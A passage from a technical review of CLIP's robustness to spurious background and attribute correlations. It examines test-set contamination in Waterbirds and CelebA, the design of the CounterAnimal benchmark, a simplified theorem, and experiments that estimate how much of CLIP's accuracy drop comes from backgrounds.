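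They offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models. They easily found LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's distortions. Models also did worse on LAION-C, even when both tests used the same 16 broad classes. Finally, they computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their features:

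$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION, measured with features from a CLIP encoder, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. The difficulty of LAION-C is weaker evidence that it differs from LAION, because a distortion can make images harder to classify just by hiding more of the object.

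Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on distorted ImageNet pictures, having not previously trained it on these distortions. Its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, which shows how much familiarity can matter. Even without such training, the best of their 58 models matched or beat the best human participants, so web-trained models can sometimes handle unfamiliar distortions well.

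The same reasoning applies to the rare groups in Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land are rare in its training set, but the web has many photographs of ducks on lawns and gulls on rooftops. If CLIP does well on this group because it learned from such photographs, its score isn't inflated, since it has learned to recognise waterbirds away from water. But the score wouldn't show that CLIP can cope with a combination it has never seen. To test that, researchers could train a classifier to find pictures of waterbirds on land in LAION, remove them and retrain CLIP, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions.

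### Can CLIP name the people in CelebA?

There is evidence that CLIP's training data included many of the people in CelebA, though not necessarily the same photographs. Radford and colleagues tested whether CLIP could identify the celebrities in about 8,000 CelebA images. The ViT-L/14 model chose the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% from 1,000, where guessing would give 1% and 0.1%. It could only have learned these names from its training data.

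In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a person was in CLIP's training data by checking whether CLIP could name that person. They showed CLIP up to 30 photographs of the person and had it choose from 1,000 names, using 21 prompts. If the right name was the most frequent choice for at least one prompt, they concluded that CLIP had trained on captioned photographs of that person.

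They first searched the captions of LAION-400M for 507 actors from another face dataset and found all of them. To find absent actors, they had to search for European actors who were less known internationally, and only 8 of those 18 were missing. On people who appeared fewer than 300 times, the test was right more than 69% of the time, and it never wrongly flagged any of the 8 absent actors. With only eight people, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 30%.

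A controlled experiment on a smaller dataset is more convincing. Hintersdorf and colleagues added 75 captioned photographs of each of 100 people to the training data, left out another 100 people, and trained CLIP from scratch. The test identified more than 95% of the people they had added and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. When they added only one photograph per person, the test still identified about a quarter of them with ViT-B/32.

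These tests use new photographs of people, so a correct name is not evidence that CLIP saw a particular CelebA image. Recognising the person could still affect the hair-colour test. If captions often describe an actor as blond, CLIP might associate that actor's face with the word and give the right answer without relying on the hair in the picture. How often this happens is unknown.

### Which way would contamination bias the score?

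Suppose that a share $c$ of the images in every group has copies in the training data, and that CLIP gets all of those right. If $a_g$ is its accuracy on the other images in group $g$, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-c)\,a_g + c$$

Every group's score rises, and the lowest score rises most because that group has the most errors to correct. The gap between any two groups is multiplied by $1-c$. So when CLIP has seen images from both common and rare groups, contamination makes CLIP look less dependent on the spurious feature than it is.

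One OpenAI model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of waterbirds on land. Suppose 12.1% of the birds had copies in the training data, as in Birdsnap, and the model classified all of those correctly, even against a new background. Its accuracies on the other birds would then be 86.7% and 66.0%, a gap of 20.7 points instead of 18.2. This is an extreme case. If the model were only 5 points more accurate on copied birds, as estimated for Birdsnap, each score would be only 0.6 points too high.

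Contamination could instead widen the gap if CLIP had seen copies only from the common groups, because their accuracy would rise while worst-group accuracy stayed the same. This is unlikely for the bird photographs in Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues assigned the test backgrounds at random. A gull's original photograph is equally likely to be on the web whether they pasted the gull onto a lake or into a forest. The original photographs might strengthen CLIP's association between gulls and the sea, but a few thousand CUB photographs would hardly matter among so many other pictures of gulls by the sea.

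CelebA has no such protection, because its test images are whole photographs and nobody assigned hair colour or gender at random. Captions may mention hair more often for blond women than for blond men, so copies of the test images in CLIP's training data could raise accuracy more for the women and widen the gap. The rare group is also small, with only 180 blond men in the *SegDebias* test. CLIP probably classified 131 of them correctly, or 72.8%. If it got 22 of those right because it had trained on copies of the photographs, its accuracy on the other 158 men would be 69.0%.

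Contamination could also distort comparisons between models. In the naming test by Hintersdorf and colleagues, ViT-L/14 identified more of the people in LAION than the smaller encoders did, so larger models may also gain more from copies of test images in their training data. Researchers can reduce this distortion by excluding confirmed copies or by using photographs taken after the training data was collected. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from recent photographs on the nature site iNaturalist.

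## What did a benchmark built from CLIP's own errors find?

CounterAnimal is a set of real animal photographs that Wang and colleagues selected using the errors of one CLIP model. It compares a model's accuracy on the same kind of animal in two backgrounds, one where that CLIP model did well and one where it did badly. All 28 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on the second background, by 6.6 to 30.2 percentage points. ImageNet models tended to have smaller drops, but only by about 2 points when compared with CLIP models that did equally well on the first background.

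### Selecting the animals and backgrounds

Waterbirds starts from a correlation that its designers chose. Wang and colleagues instead let a CLIP model's mistakes decide which backgrounds to test:

1. They searched iNaturalist for animals that are also ImageNet classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed poor photographs by hand, such as those with a wrong label, damaged pixels, more than one kind of animal, or an animal that was mostly hidden or too small.
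3. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, including water, grass, snow, sky, road and human (for example, an insect on someone's hand). They left out photographs whose background was hard to label.
4. They classified the photographs with a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. The prompt was "A photo of" followed by a class name, and the model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet names.
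5. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The resulting benchmark has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Its main measure is the accuracy drop, or accuracy on the easy group minus accuracy on the hard group. Wang and colleagues compute the drop for each class and then average over the classes, so an animal with many photographs counts no more than one with few.

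| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Hand | 17.02% |

These accuracies come from the model used to select the backgrounds. Its drops in accuracy range from 7.8 points for king snakes to 67.7 for water snakes, which it recognised far better in water than on the ground. As with "waterbird", the class name contains the easy background, "water", so the prompt may favour pictures of water.

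The design avoids two problems with Waterbirds. It uses real photographs instead of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and it compares backgrounds within a single class. If CLIP rarely predicts "vulture" for any picture, its accuracy on vultures falls on both backgrounds. This bias can still affect the size of the accuracy drop between backgrounds, but it no longer looks like a background difference by itself.

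However, "easy" and "hard" describe how well one model did, not how common a background is. The first version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), called the groups "common" and "counter". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, still describes them as typical habitats and uncommon backgrounds. The two descriptions agree for polar bears, but the selection rule doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues also counted backgrounds in LAION search results for the animals, which provides evidence about whether the hard backgrounds are rare.

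### Do other CLIP models make the same errors?

Accuracy fell by 30.2 points on average for the model used to select the backgrounds, partly because of the selection itself. With groups averaging about 145 photographs, two accuracies near 50% can easily differ by 5 points by chance, and choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such differences more likely. Most of the drops are far too large to be due to chance alone, but results from models that were not used in the selection are better evidence.

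| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (the selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |

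The other two ViT-B/32 models drop by 6 to 7 points less, which roughly indicates how much of the original 30 points is specific to the model used for the selection. The rest carries over even to OpenAI's models, which were trained on separately collected data. But for a few animals, including hyenas and beavers, Wang and colleagues report that some other CLIP models did better on the "hard" background, which they attribute to overfitting in the selection.

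Wang and colleagues also repeated the tests with the average of 80 prompts. The selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and they conclude that their selection mainly overfitted the prompt, not the model. That seems too strong, because the drops of the ViT-B/32 models trained on other data also shrank, by 3.4 to 5.5 points. Only a small part of the improvement was specific to the selecting model, and its drop was still the largest of the four.

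A drop in accuracy that many CLIP models share is good evidence that the hard photographs are hard for CLIP in general. It is weaker evidence that the background causes the drop, because photographs of vultures in trees differ from those of vultures in the sky in pose and distance too. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to such differences.

### Models that trained on these very classes

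Wang and colleagues tested 15 ImageNet models and found drops of 7.7 to 20.3 points. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet drops by 10.0 points, from 85.0% to 75.0%, half the drop of the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CounterAnimal captures spurious features specific to CLIP's training data. In the first version of the paper, they offered the same explanation as a conjecture.

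One objection is that all 45 animals are ImageNet classes, so the ImageNet models trained on labelled examples of exactly the categories in the test. They learned which photographs are labelled "garter snake" in ImageNet and which are labelled "water snake". Zero-shot CLIP has to work out these distinctions from the class names, some of which are unusual, such as "ice bear" for a polar bear and "water ouzel" for a dipper.

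Most of CLIP's mistakes seem to be confusions between similar classes. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the right answer among its top five choices for 93.2% of the hard photographs, but its first choice is right for only 70.3%. When Wang and colleagues cut the options from 1,000 names to the 20 most confusing for each animal, the model's drop in accuracy on the hard photographs shrank only from 15.1 to 14.3 points. Training on labelled images could help a lot with such fine distinctions.

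The size of the drop also depends on overall accuracy. In the test with 20 names, the language model LLaVA-1.5 dropped only 10.0 points, but it got 40.1% of the easy photographs right. That drop was a quarter of its correct answers, a larger share than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy group avoids this problem and partly corrects for the advantage of labelled training.

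The next table shows that comparison, using the published scores. It includes every CLIP model whose accuracy on the easy photographs is within half a point of an ImageNet model's, except those that share the selecting model's architecture or training data. DFN-2B, DFN-5B and DataComp-1B are web datasets with stricter filtering than LAION. The last column is positive when the ImageNet model does better on the hard photographs.

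| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | Closest ImageNet model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet lead on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | −0.4 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50x64, OpenAI | 80.3% | 66.8% | ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% | −2.4 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 68.2% | 1.9 |
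| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 4.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 4.7 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 88.6% | 79.1% | ConvNeXt-B | 88.6% | 80.5% | 1.4 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 1.6 |

The ImageNet model is ahead in six of the eight pairs, and its average lead over all eight is 1.8 points. So ImageNet models are more robust on this benchmark, but by much less than the comparison between the two ViT-B/16 models suggests. Most of that 10-point difference comes from the ImageNet model being better at these classes overall.

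Part of the remaining lead comes from the prompts. With 80 prompts, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 85.8% on the easy group and 73.2% on the hard group, which reduces the ImageNet ViT-B/16's lead from 4.7 to 1.8 points. The selection also favours ImageNet models, because it consists of photographs that a CLIP model got wrong. ImageNet models lost their advantage on a second split, which Wang and colleagues made with an ImageNet model.

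Matching models on easy accuracy doesn't fully answer the objection, since labelled training might help most when an animal is hard to recognise. It would be fairer to train a simple classifier on CLIP's image embeddings with ImageNet's labels, so that both models learned the classes from the same examples. But the classifier could learn ImageNet's own spurious features, as the classifiers that Zhang and Ré trained on ResNet-50's embeddings seem to have learned those of Waterbirds and CelebA.

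### A theorem with two features

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why CLIP's training would produce such shortcuts. Their simplified world has two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and two numbers describe each image-caption pair:

- The object feature has an average of $y$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$.
- The background feature has an average of $\mu_{\text{spu}}\,a$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$. Here $a$ is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class $y$ with probability $p_{\text{spu}}$.

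The image and the caption both contain these two numbers, plus some noise. The two encoders are linear, meaning that each one just multiplies its input by a matrix ($W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text). A simpler formula replaces CLIP's loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \big[(s_{ij} - s_{ii}) + (s_{ji} - s_{ii})\big] + \frac{\rho}{2} \lVert W_I^{\top} W_T \rVert_F^2$$

The first part falls when real pairs have higher similarity ($s_{ii}$) than mismatched pairs ($s_{ij}$), and the second part stops the weights from growing without limit. In the best solution, the encoders learn how strongly each image feature is associated with each caption feature in the training data. If polar bears nearly always appear on snow, then snow in an image raises its similarity to the caption "polar bear", even when the image contains no bear.

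The theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate for images where the background disagrees with the class. It depends on how heavily the trained model weighs the two features of an image. The weight is $A = 1 + \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ for the object and $B = 2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}} - 1$ for the background. Apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows, the bound is $1 - \Phi(\kappa_1)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution and

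$$\kappa_1 = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{A^2 \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 + B^2 \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}$$

Take $\sigma_{\text{inv}} = 1$, $\mu_{\text{spu}} = 2$, $p_{\text{spu}} = 0.95$ and $\sigma_{\text{spu}} = 0.5$. The background is then twice as strong as the object and less noisy, and it agrees with the class 95% of the time, as in the Waterbirds training set. The weights are $A = 2$ and $B = 2.8$, so the formula gives

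$$\kappa_1 = \frac{2 - 2.8}{\sqrt{2^2 \times 1 + 2.8^2 \times 0.25}} = \frac{-0.8}{2.44} \approx -0.33$$

and $1 - \Phi(-0.33)$ is about 0.63. The model therefore gets at least 63% of the conflicting images wrong, which is worse than guessing. A matching formula in the theorem puts its accuracy at 97.5% or more when background and class agree. A model that used only the object feature would make 16% errors on both kinds of image.

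The exact number is less reliable than the general conclusion because the proof is inconsistent about the strength of the background. By the definitions above, the average product of the two features in training is $\mu_{\text{spu}}(2p_{\text{spu}} - 1)$, but the proof uses $2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}} - 1$. It also sets the background strength of a test image to 1 instead of $\mu_{\text{spu}}$. Correcting both raises the error rate in the example from 63% to about 77%.

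More importantly, the theorem's assumptions may not describe CLIP well. The theorem requires the background to be a stronger signal than the object, with $\mu_{\text{spu}}$ at least 1.5 in this example. If both were equally strong ($\mu_{\text{spu}} = 1$), the formula would give a 30% error rate on conflicting images. This is still nearly twice the rate for a model that uses only the object, but the model would no longer follow the background most of the time. The theorem also assumes an almost perfect correlation between background and class, and nobody has established that LAION contains correlations this strong.

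The simplified loss gives every mismatched caption equal weight, whereas CLIP's real loss puts most weight on the wrong captions that score highest. This difference could protect CLIP from learning shortcuts. For a photograph of a polar bear on snow, the high-scoring wrong captions may include one for an Arctic fox on snow, and the model has to look at the animal to tell the two apart. Linear encoders also can't learn the complicated visual features that deep networks use to recognise animals.

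Finally, the theorem doesn't cover ImageNet models. It shows that matching images with captions can produce a background shortcut, but not that ordinary training with labels would produce a weaker one, so it can't explain the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models on CounterAnimal.

### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

To compare the two kinds of training, Wang and colleagues created ColoredCOCO, which shows nine kinds of object on plain coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class have that class's assigned colour, and the other 20% have one of ten random colours. In the conflicting test set, objects appear on other classes' colours, so a model that relied only on colour would misclassify nearly every image.

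The researchers trained OpenAI's CLIP models further in three ways. In two, they used CLIP's loss with captions that named either the object alone ("a photo of" the object) or the object and the colour of its background. In the third, they added an ordinary classifier to the image encoder and trained the whole network. The captions with colours test whether mentioning the background, as in "a gull on a rooftop", helps CLIP separate the object from it.

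| Encoder | Further training | Usual colours | Conflicting colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP's loss, object in caption | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP's loss, object and colour in caption | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary classifier | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's loss, object in caption | 97.9% | 21.0% |
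| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's loss, object and colour in caption | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary classifier | 94.8% | 1.3% |

All three kinds of training produced a strong colour shortcut. On conflicting colours, five of the six trained models scored below the 11% expected from random guessing. The models could still recognise the objects. If the test with usual colours has the same 80-to-20 mix as the training set, ResNet-50's score of 95.7% means it recognised at least three-quarters of the objects on random colours. It followed the colour mainly when the colour was associated with another class.

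CLIP's loss did not consistently prevent reliance on colour. It did better than the ordinary classifier for ViT-B/16 with object captions, but worse for ResNet-50. Naming the colour in the captions lowered accuracy on conflicting colours for both encoders, which suggests that more descriptive captions would not be enough.

CLIP's errors might arise because its text encoder doesn't properly separate "airplane" from "brown background". Wang and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with coloured handwritten digits, replacing the captions with a perfect code that listed the digit and the colour separately. Across 24 settings, the contrastive model and the ordinary classifier never differed by more than about 4 points. With ten digits and a strong colour correlation, for example, the contrastive model scored 48.0% on the affected digits when the colours were reversed, and the classifier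 scored 52.1%.

These experiments are good evidence that CLIP's loss doesn't prevent shortcuts when a small dataset contains a strong correlation. They are less informative about training on the web. With only nine object captions, matching images with captions is almost the same task as choosing among nine labels, so the similar results are not surprising. Wang and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on the usual colours, which favours models that use colour. The colours hardly affected the zero-shot models, which lost less than 2 points, so the shortcut in ColoredCOCO came almost entirely from the further training.

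## Are CounterAnimal's hard images hard because of their backgrounds?

Attempts to remove or discount the effect of backgrounds suggest that the backgrounds account for only a tenth to two-fifths of the drop in CLIP's accuracy on CounterAnimal. The rest probably comes from other differences between the photographs, such as the animal's pose, colour or distance from the camera.

### What the selection guarantees

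Wang and colleagues formed the easy and hard groups from the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst. That model was bound to show a drop, whatever made the hard photographs hard. For one animal, its accuracy on background $b$ is

$$A_b = m + s_b + d_b + e_b$$

where $m$ is its usual accuracy on that animal, $s_b$ is the effect of the background itself, $d_b$ is the effect of everything else that tends to differ in photographs with that background, and $e_b$ is chance. The drop is then

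$$A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{hard}} = (s_{\text{easy}} - s_{\text{hard}}) + (d_{\text{easy}} - d_{\text{hard}}) + (e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}})$$

Only the first bracket measures a shortcut, but pairs of backgrounds are selected by the total. This favours pairs for which all three differences are in the same direction.

Chance alone can produce a sizeable drop in accuracy. Suppose that backgrounds made no difference, that the model got half of all photographs right, and that each animal had four backgrounds with 145 photographs each. The model's accuracy on an animal's best and worst backgrounds would still differ by 8.5 points on average. Testing other CLIP models on the same photographs removes only some of this chance difference, because a group that happens to contain many blurry photographs can also be harder for those models.

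The middle bracket is a bigger problem because collecting more photographs doesn't shrink it. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, so switching from photographs on snow to photographs on grass also changes the animal's colour. A whiptail lizard whose background is "human" is being held by someone. In each case CLIP could do worse on the hard group even if the background had no effect on its predictions.

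### Splitting the photographs with an ImageNet model

Wang and colleagues repeated their procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in place of the CLIP model, and called the resulting dataset CounterAnimal-I. If each version captured the shortcuts of one kind of model, ImageNet models should lose more accuracy on CounterAnimal-I than on the original, and CLIP models should lose less.

| Model | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
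|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Average of the other 14 ImageNet models | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| Average of the other 27 CLIP models | 16.6 | 15.6 |

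The ImageNet models behave as expected, but the CLIP models don't. Apart from the model used to select the original groups, the CLIP models lose almost as much accuracy on photographs that were hard for an ImageNet model as on those that were hard for a CLIP model. The comparison is rough because the two versions contain different groups of photographs, but it suggests that only about 1 point of the average CLIP model's drop on CounterAnimal is specific to CLIP.

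The remaining drop could come from photographs that are hard for any model, or from shortcuts that CLIP and ImageNet models share. Wang and colleagues list the backgrounds of nine animals in both versions and conclude that the two kinds of model learn very different spurious features. However, the easy background, the one that would serve as a shortcut, is the same for eight of the nine, and the differences are mostly in the hard backgrounds. For example, both the CLIP model and the ResNet-50 recognized box turtles best on grass and agamas best on rock.

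The ImageNet models' drops probably grow so much because these models all learned from the same labelled images and so tend to make the same mistakes as the ResNet-50, whereas the CLIP models learned from several different datasets. The model used for selection largely determines which kind of model looks more robust. On CounterAnimal-I, the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and the ImageNet model ConvNeXt-S both score 88.9% on the easy group, but the CLIP model scores 3.2 points higher on the hard group.

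### How common are the easy backgrounds?

If the drop reflects a correlation in web data, the easy backgrounds should be more common there than the hard ones. Wang and colleagues checked this with Have I Been Trained, a website that searches LAION-5B. They took the 100 images that best matched each animal's name, discarded drawings, irrelevant pictures and images with unclear backgrounds, and counted how many of the rest showed each background. They say they checked 10 animals, but their table lists 44.

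The easy background is more common for 36 of the 44 animals. The hard one is more common for bramblings, scorpions, centipedes, ptarmigans, arctic foxes, jaguars and beavers, and minks are tied at one photograph each. For ten animals, fewer than 10 photographs showed either background, and only one flamingo photograph did. The vulture count compares the wrong backgrounds. It has 9 photographs on grass and 1 in the sky, but the benchmark's easy vultures are in the sky and its hard ones are in trees.

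The website probably ranks images by CLIP similarity, as LAION's own search index does. If so, the first 100 results are the images in which a CLIP model most readily recognises the animal, and they would favour easy backgrounds even if LAION-5B as a whole did not.

Even taken at face value, the counts don't predict which animals have large drops. The table shows examples, with the drops for the selecting model and OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

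| Animal | Easy background (images) | Hard background (images) | Selecting model's drop | OpenAI model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African hunting dog | Grass (78) | Tree (3) | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Prairie chicken | Grass (61) | Snow (1) | 42.6 | 28.4 |
| Hyena | Grass (36) | Road (8) | 10.2 | −3.4 |
| Garter snake | Grass (36) | Earth (28) | 48.3 | 44.3 |
| Water snake | Water (34) | Ground (29) | 67.7 | 64.3 |
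| Arctic fox | Snow (23) | Grass (26) | 41.4 | 24.4 |

Excluding the vulture, 33 animals have at least 10 counted photographs. For 15 of them, the easy background is at least five times as common as the hard one, and the OpenAI model's average drop is about 24 points. Its average drop is about 22 points for the other 18, where the counts are closer or the hard background is more common. The difference is reversed for the selecting model, whose average drop is 30 points for the first group and 32 for the second.

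This is evidence against a simple account in which rarer backgrounds cause more errors, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. What matters is whether the background favours one animal over its rivals. Grass is the usual background for hunting dogs, but it is also common for hyenas, lions and cheetahs, so it gives CLIP little reason to prefer "hunting dog". Water is only slightly more common than ground in the pictures of water snakes, but it may still distinguish them from garter snakes and king snakes. In symbols, the evidence that background $b$ gives for animal $y$ over its rival $y'$ is

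$$\log \frac{P(b \mid y)}{P(b \mid y')}$$

The published counts can't fill in this formula, because they cover only two backgrounds for each animal.

### Removing the background

Rubinstein and colleagues applied OCCAM, their method of classifying cut-out objects, to CounterAnimal. They reasoned that if backgrounds caused the drop, it should disappear once CLIP saw only the animals. The table gives the drops for ViT-L/14 when the objects were found by HQES, a model trained to outline them, or by FT-Dinosaur, which learned to separate them without labelled outlines. The last two columns show whether the researchers used the correct label to pick the animal from the objects found.

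| What CLIP sees | Outlines | Drop, label used | Drop, label not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | None | – | 15.0 |
| Cut-out on grey, cropped | FT-Dinosaur | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Cut-out on grey, cropped | HQES | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| AlphaCLIP, original photograph | None | – | 17.0 |
| AlphaCLIP, animal marked | FT-Dinosaur | 15.3 | 17.2 |
| AlphaCLIP, animal marked | HQES | 15.2 | 16.4 |

With the best outlines, the drop shrinks from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. For some other models, removing the background hardly changes the drop. It stays around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B.

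Using the correct label could have distorted the result, but probably not by much, because the drop is almost the same without it. Unlike for Waterbirds, there were no true outlines of the animals to check against, and wrongly chosen patches could have left some of the background in the "animal only" pictures.

Cropping is a more serious complication because it also enlarges the animals. If the hard animals are smaller on average, cropping helps them more, and part of the 6.5-point improvement comes from size. The effect may be modest because Wang and colleagues had already discarded photographs in which the animal didn't fill most of the frame.

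AlphaCLIP avoids cropping but leaves the background visible. With HQES outlines and the correct label, its accuracy rises from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy group and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard group, so its drop from easy to hard shrinks by only 1.8 points. Its errors fall by about a quarter on the easy group and a fifth on the hard group. If misleading backgrounds were the main problem, marking the animal should have removed a larger share of the errors on the hard group than on the easy group.

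### Where CLIP finds its evidence

*Concept Regions Matter* approaches the question through individual errors. Its method estimates which parts of a photograph led CLIP's ViT-B/16 to its answer:

1. Group the patches of the image by the similarity of their embeddings, so that a patch of water and a patch of feathers usually end up in different groups.
2. Block CLIP's attention to one group at a time, and record how much the image's similarity to the predicted class falls.
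3. Combine these changes into a heat map and compare it with outlines of the foreground and background. This decides whether an error is background-driven.
4. For each foreground-driven error, give GPT-4o the names of the predicted and correct classes and ask whether they look alike. If they do, the error is a fine-grained confusion.

The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The paper reports that 6.23% and 7.26% were background-driven, and that 60.4% were fine-grained confusions. These must be percentages of the errors, not of all photographs, because 60.4% is higher than either error rate.

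Background-driven errors therefore occur on 2.0% of easy photographs (0.0623 × 32.1%) and 3.4% of hard ones (0.0726 × 46.6%). They are about 70% more frequent on hard photographs, even though they make up nearly the same share of errors in both groups. But the increase is only 1.4 points, about a tenth of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy.

This estimate is probably too low, because the heat map shows what supports the predicted class, not what favors it over the correct one. If CLIP calls a polar bear on grass a brown bear, most of the evidence for "brown bear" will come from the bear. But the bear also supports "polar bear", and CLIP might have chosen that label if the background had been snow. The method would count this error as a fine-grained confusion even if the background caused it. The same error can be both a fine-grained confusion and a background shortcut, because when two animals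 look alike, even a weak background cue can change the prediction.

The estimate is based only on errors, so it also omits correct answers that depend on the background. In one example from the paper, the model recognises a water ouzel by the water around it. Such answers raise accuracy on the easy group and so widen the drop. The outlines also treat other prominent objects as foreground, so an error caused by a nearby bucket doesn't count as background-driven.

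### New backgrounds from an image editor

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a dataset that changes one aspect of an image at a time. It starts with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects. Emu2, an image-editing model, placed each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, which produced 33,000 images. Further changes to size, viewpoint and position brought the total to 396,000.

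The new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 23.78 points on average. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Shrinking the objects within the edited scenes also lowered accuracy, from 52.2% to 25.0%, and raised the share of errors driven by the background from 15.6% to 33.9%. CLIP seems to rely more on the background when the object is hard to see, so size and background can't be treated as entirely separate causes.

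Backgrounds may not account for all of the 23.78 points. The researchers instructed the editor to keep the object intact, but a generative model can still blur or redraw small details, such as a lizard's scales. A useful control would be to have the editor give each object a new version of its usual background. Many of the new settings are also stranger than anything in CounterAnimal, whose hard photographs show real animals where people found them. We therefore can't use COVAR to measure how much of CounterAnimal's drop comes from backgrounds.

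The edited images offer a check on the heat maps. The model gets 47.8% of the edited images wrong. By the heat maps, 15.6% of those errors come from the background, which is 7.5% of all the edited images. But the edits lower accuracy by 23.8 points, so the heat maps account for less than a third of the loss. Either the editing damaged the objects, or the heat maps miss most of the background's effect. If they miss the same share on CounterAnimal, the 1.4 points they link to the background there should be about 4.4.

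| Evidence | Model | Drop on CounterAnimal | Part due to background | Share of drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out on grey, cropped | ViT-L/14 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 43% |
| AlphaCLIP, animal marked | ViT-L/14 | 17.0 | 1.8 | 11% |
| Heat maps of errors | ViT-B/16 | 14.5 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Heat maps, adjusted using COVAR | ViT-B/16 | 14.5 | 4.4 | 30% |

These limits are rough. The first estimate may be too high because of cropping, and the second and third are probably too low. The last is only a guess, since it assumes that the editing did no harm. But backgrounds account for less than half of the drop in every estimate.

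### Pairs of birds with opposite backgrounds

Two papers from 2026 use CounterAnimal as training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* trains classifiers on two pairs of birds, using photographs in which each bird appears on only one background. *SwordBench* includes CounterAnimal among its datasets for removing biases, and trains small classifiers on top of frozen image encoders. These results, like Waterbirds scores for trained networks, partly reflect what the new classifiers learned from the benchmark's photographs, so they can't be compared with drops in zero-shot accuracy.

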